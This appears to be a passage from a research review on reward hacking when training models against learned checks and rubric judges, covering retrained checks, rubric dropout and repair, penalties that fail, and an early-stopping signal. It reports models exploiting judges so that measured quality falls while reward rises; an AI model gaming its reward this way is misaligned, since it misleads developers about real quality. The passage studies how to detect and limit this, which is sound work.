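*The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep updating their checks. Experiments by Reddy M and Karmakar give this some support. When they trained a model against a fixed learned check, the quality measured by running its programs fell by 90%. When they retrained the check on the true results for 10% of the outputs, quality was six times as high as with the fixed check. Updating the check with the same number of labels from a model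 judge worked less well.

The source of the new labels therefore matters, and so does how the check uses them. Simply showing a model judge a list of its past mistakes made its scores less accurate. For data analyses, the labels could come from independent re-analysis of a sample of reports, though that would be harder to organise than running short programs.

Two methods change the rubric instead of the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step, so the model doesn't optimise for the same criteria at every step. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training. Dropping criteria can't help with a quality that no criterion mentions, and it probably helps little if the judge has the same bias on every criterion.

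### Limiting the optimisation

Developers can also stop training before the model exploits the check too much. A common way to limit this exploitation is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, this didn't prevent reward hacking against the judges that scored without reasoning.

Early stopping works better with a signal for when to stop. The training reward is a poor signal because, under the weak judge, it kept rising after the reference panel's scores had peaked. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, let it write answers, and measure how likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. As long as that likelihood is rising, the model is still learning to do what the rubric asks. In all four main training runs, the likelihood peaked within 100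 steps of the panel's peak.

Stopping on this signal would have ended the weak-judge runs at about the right time, before quality fell further. But the signal tracks agreement with the rubric, so it wouldn't show the loss of conciseness and accuracy that occurred even under the strong judge.
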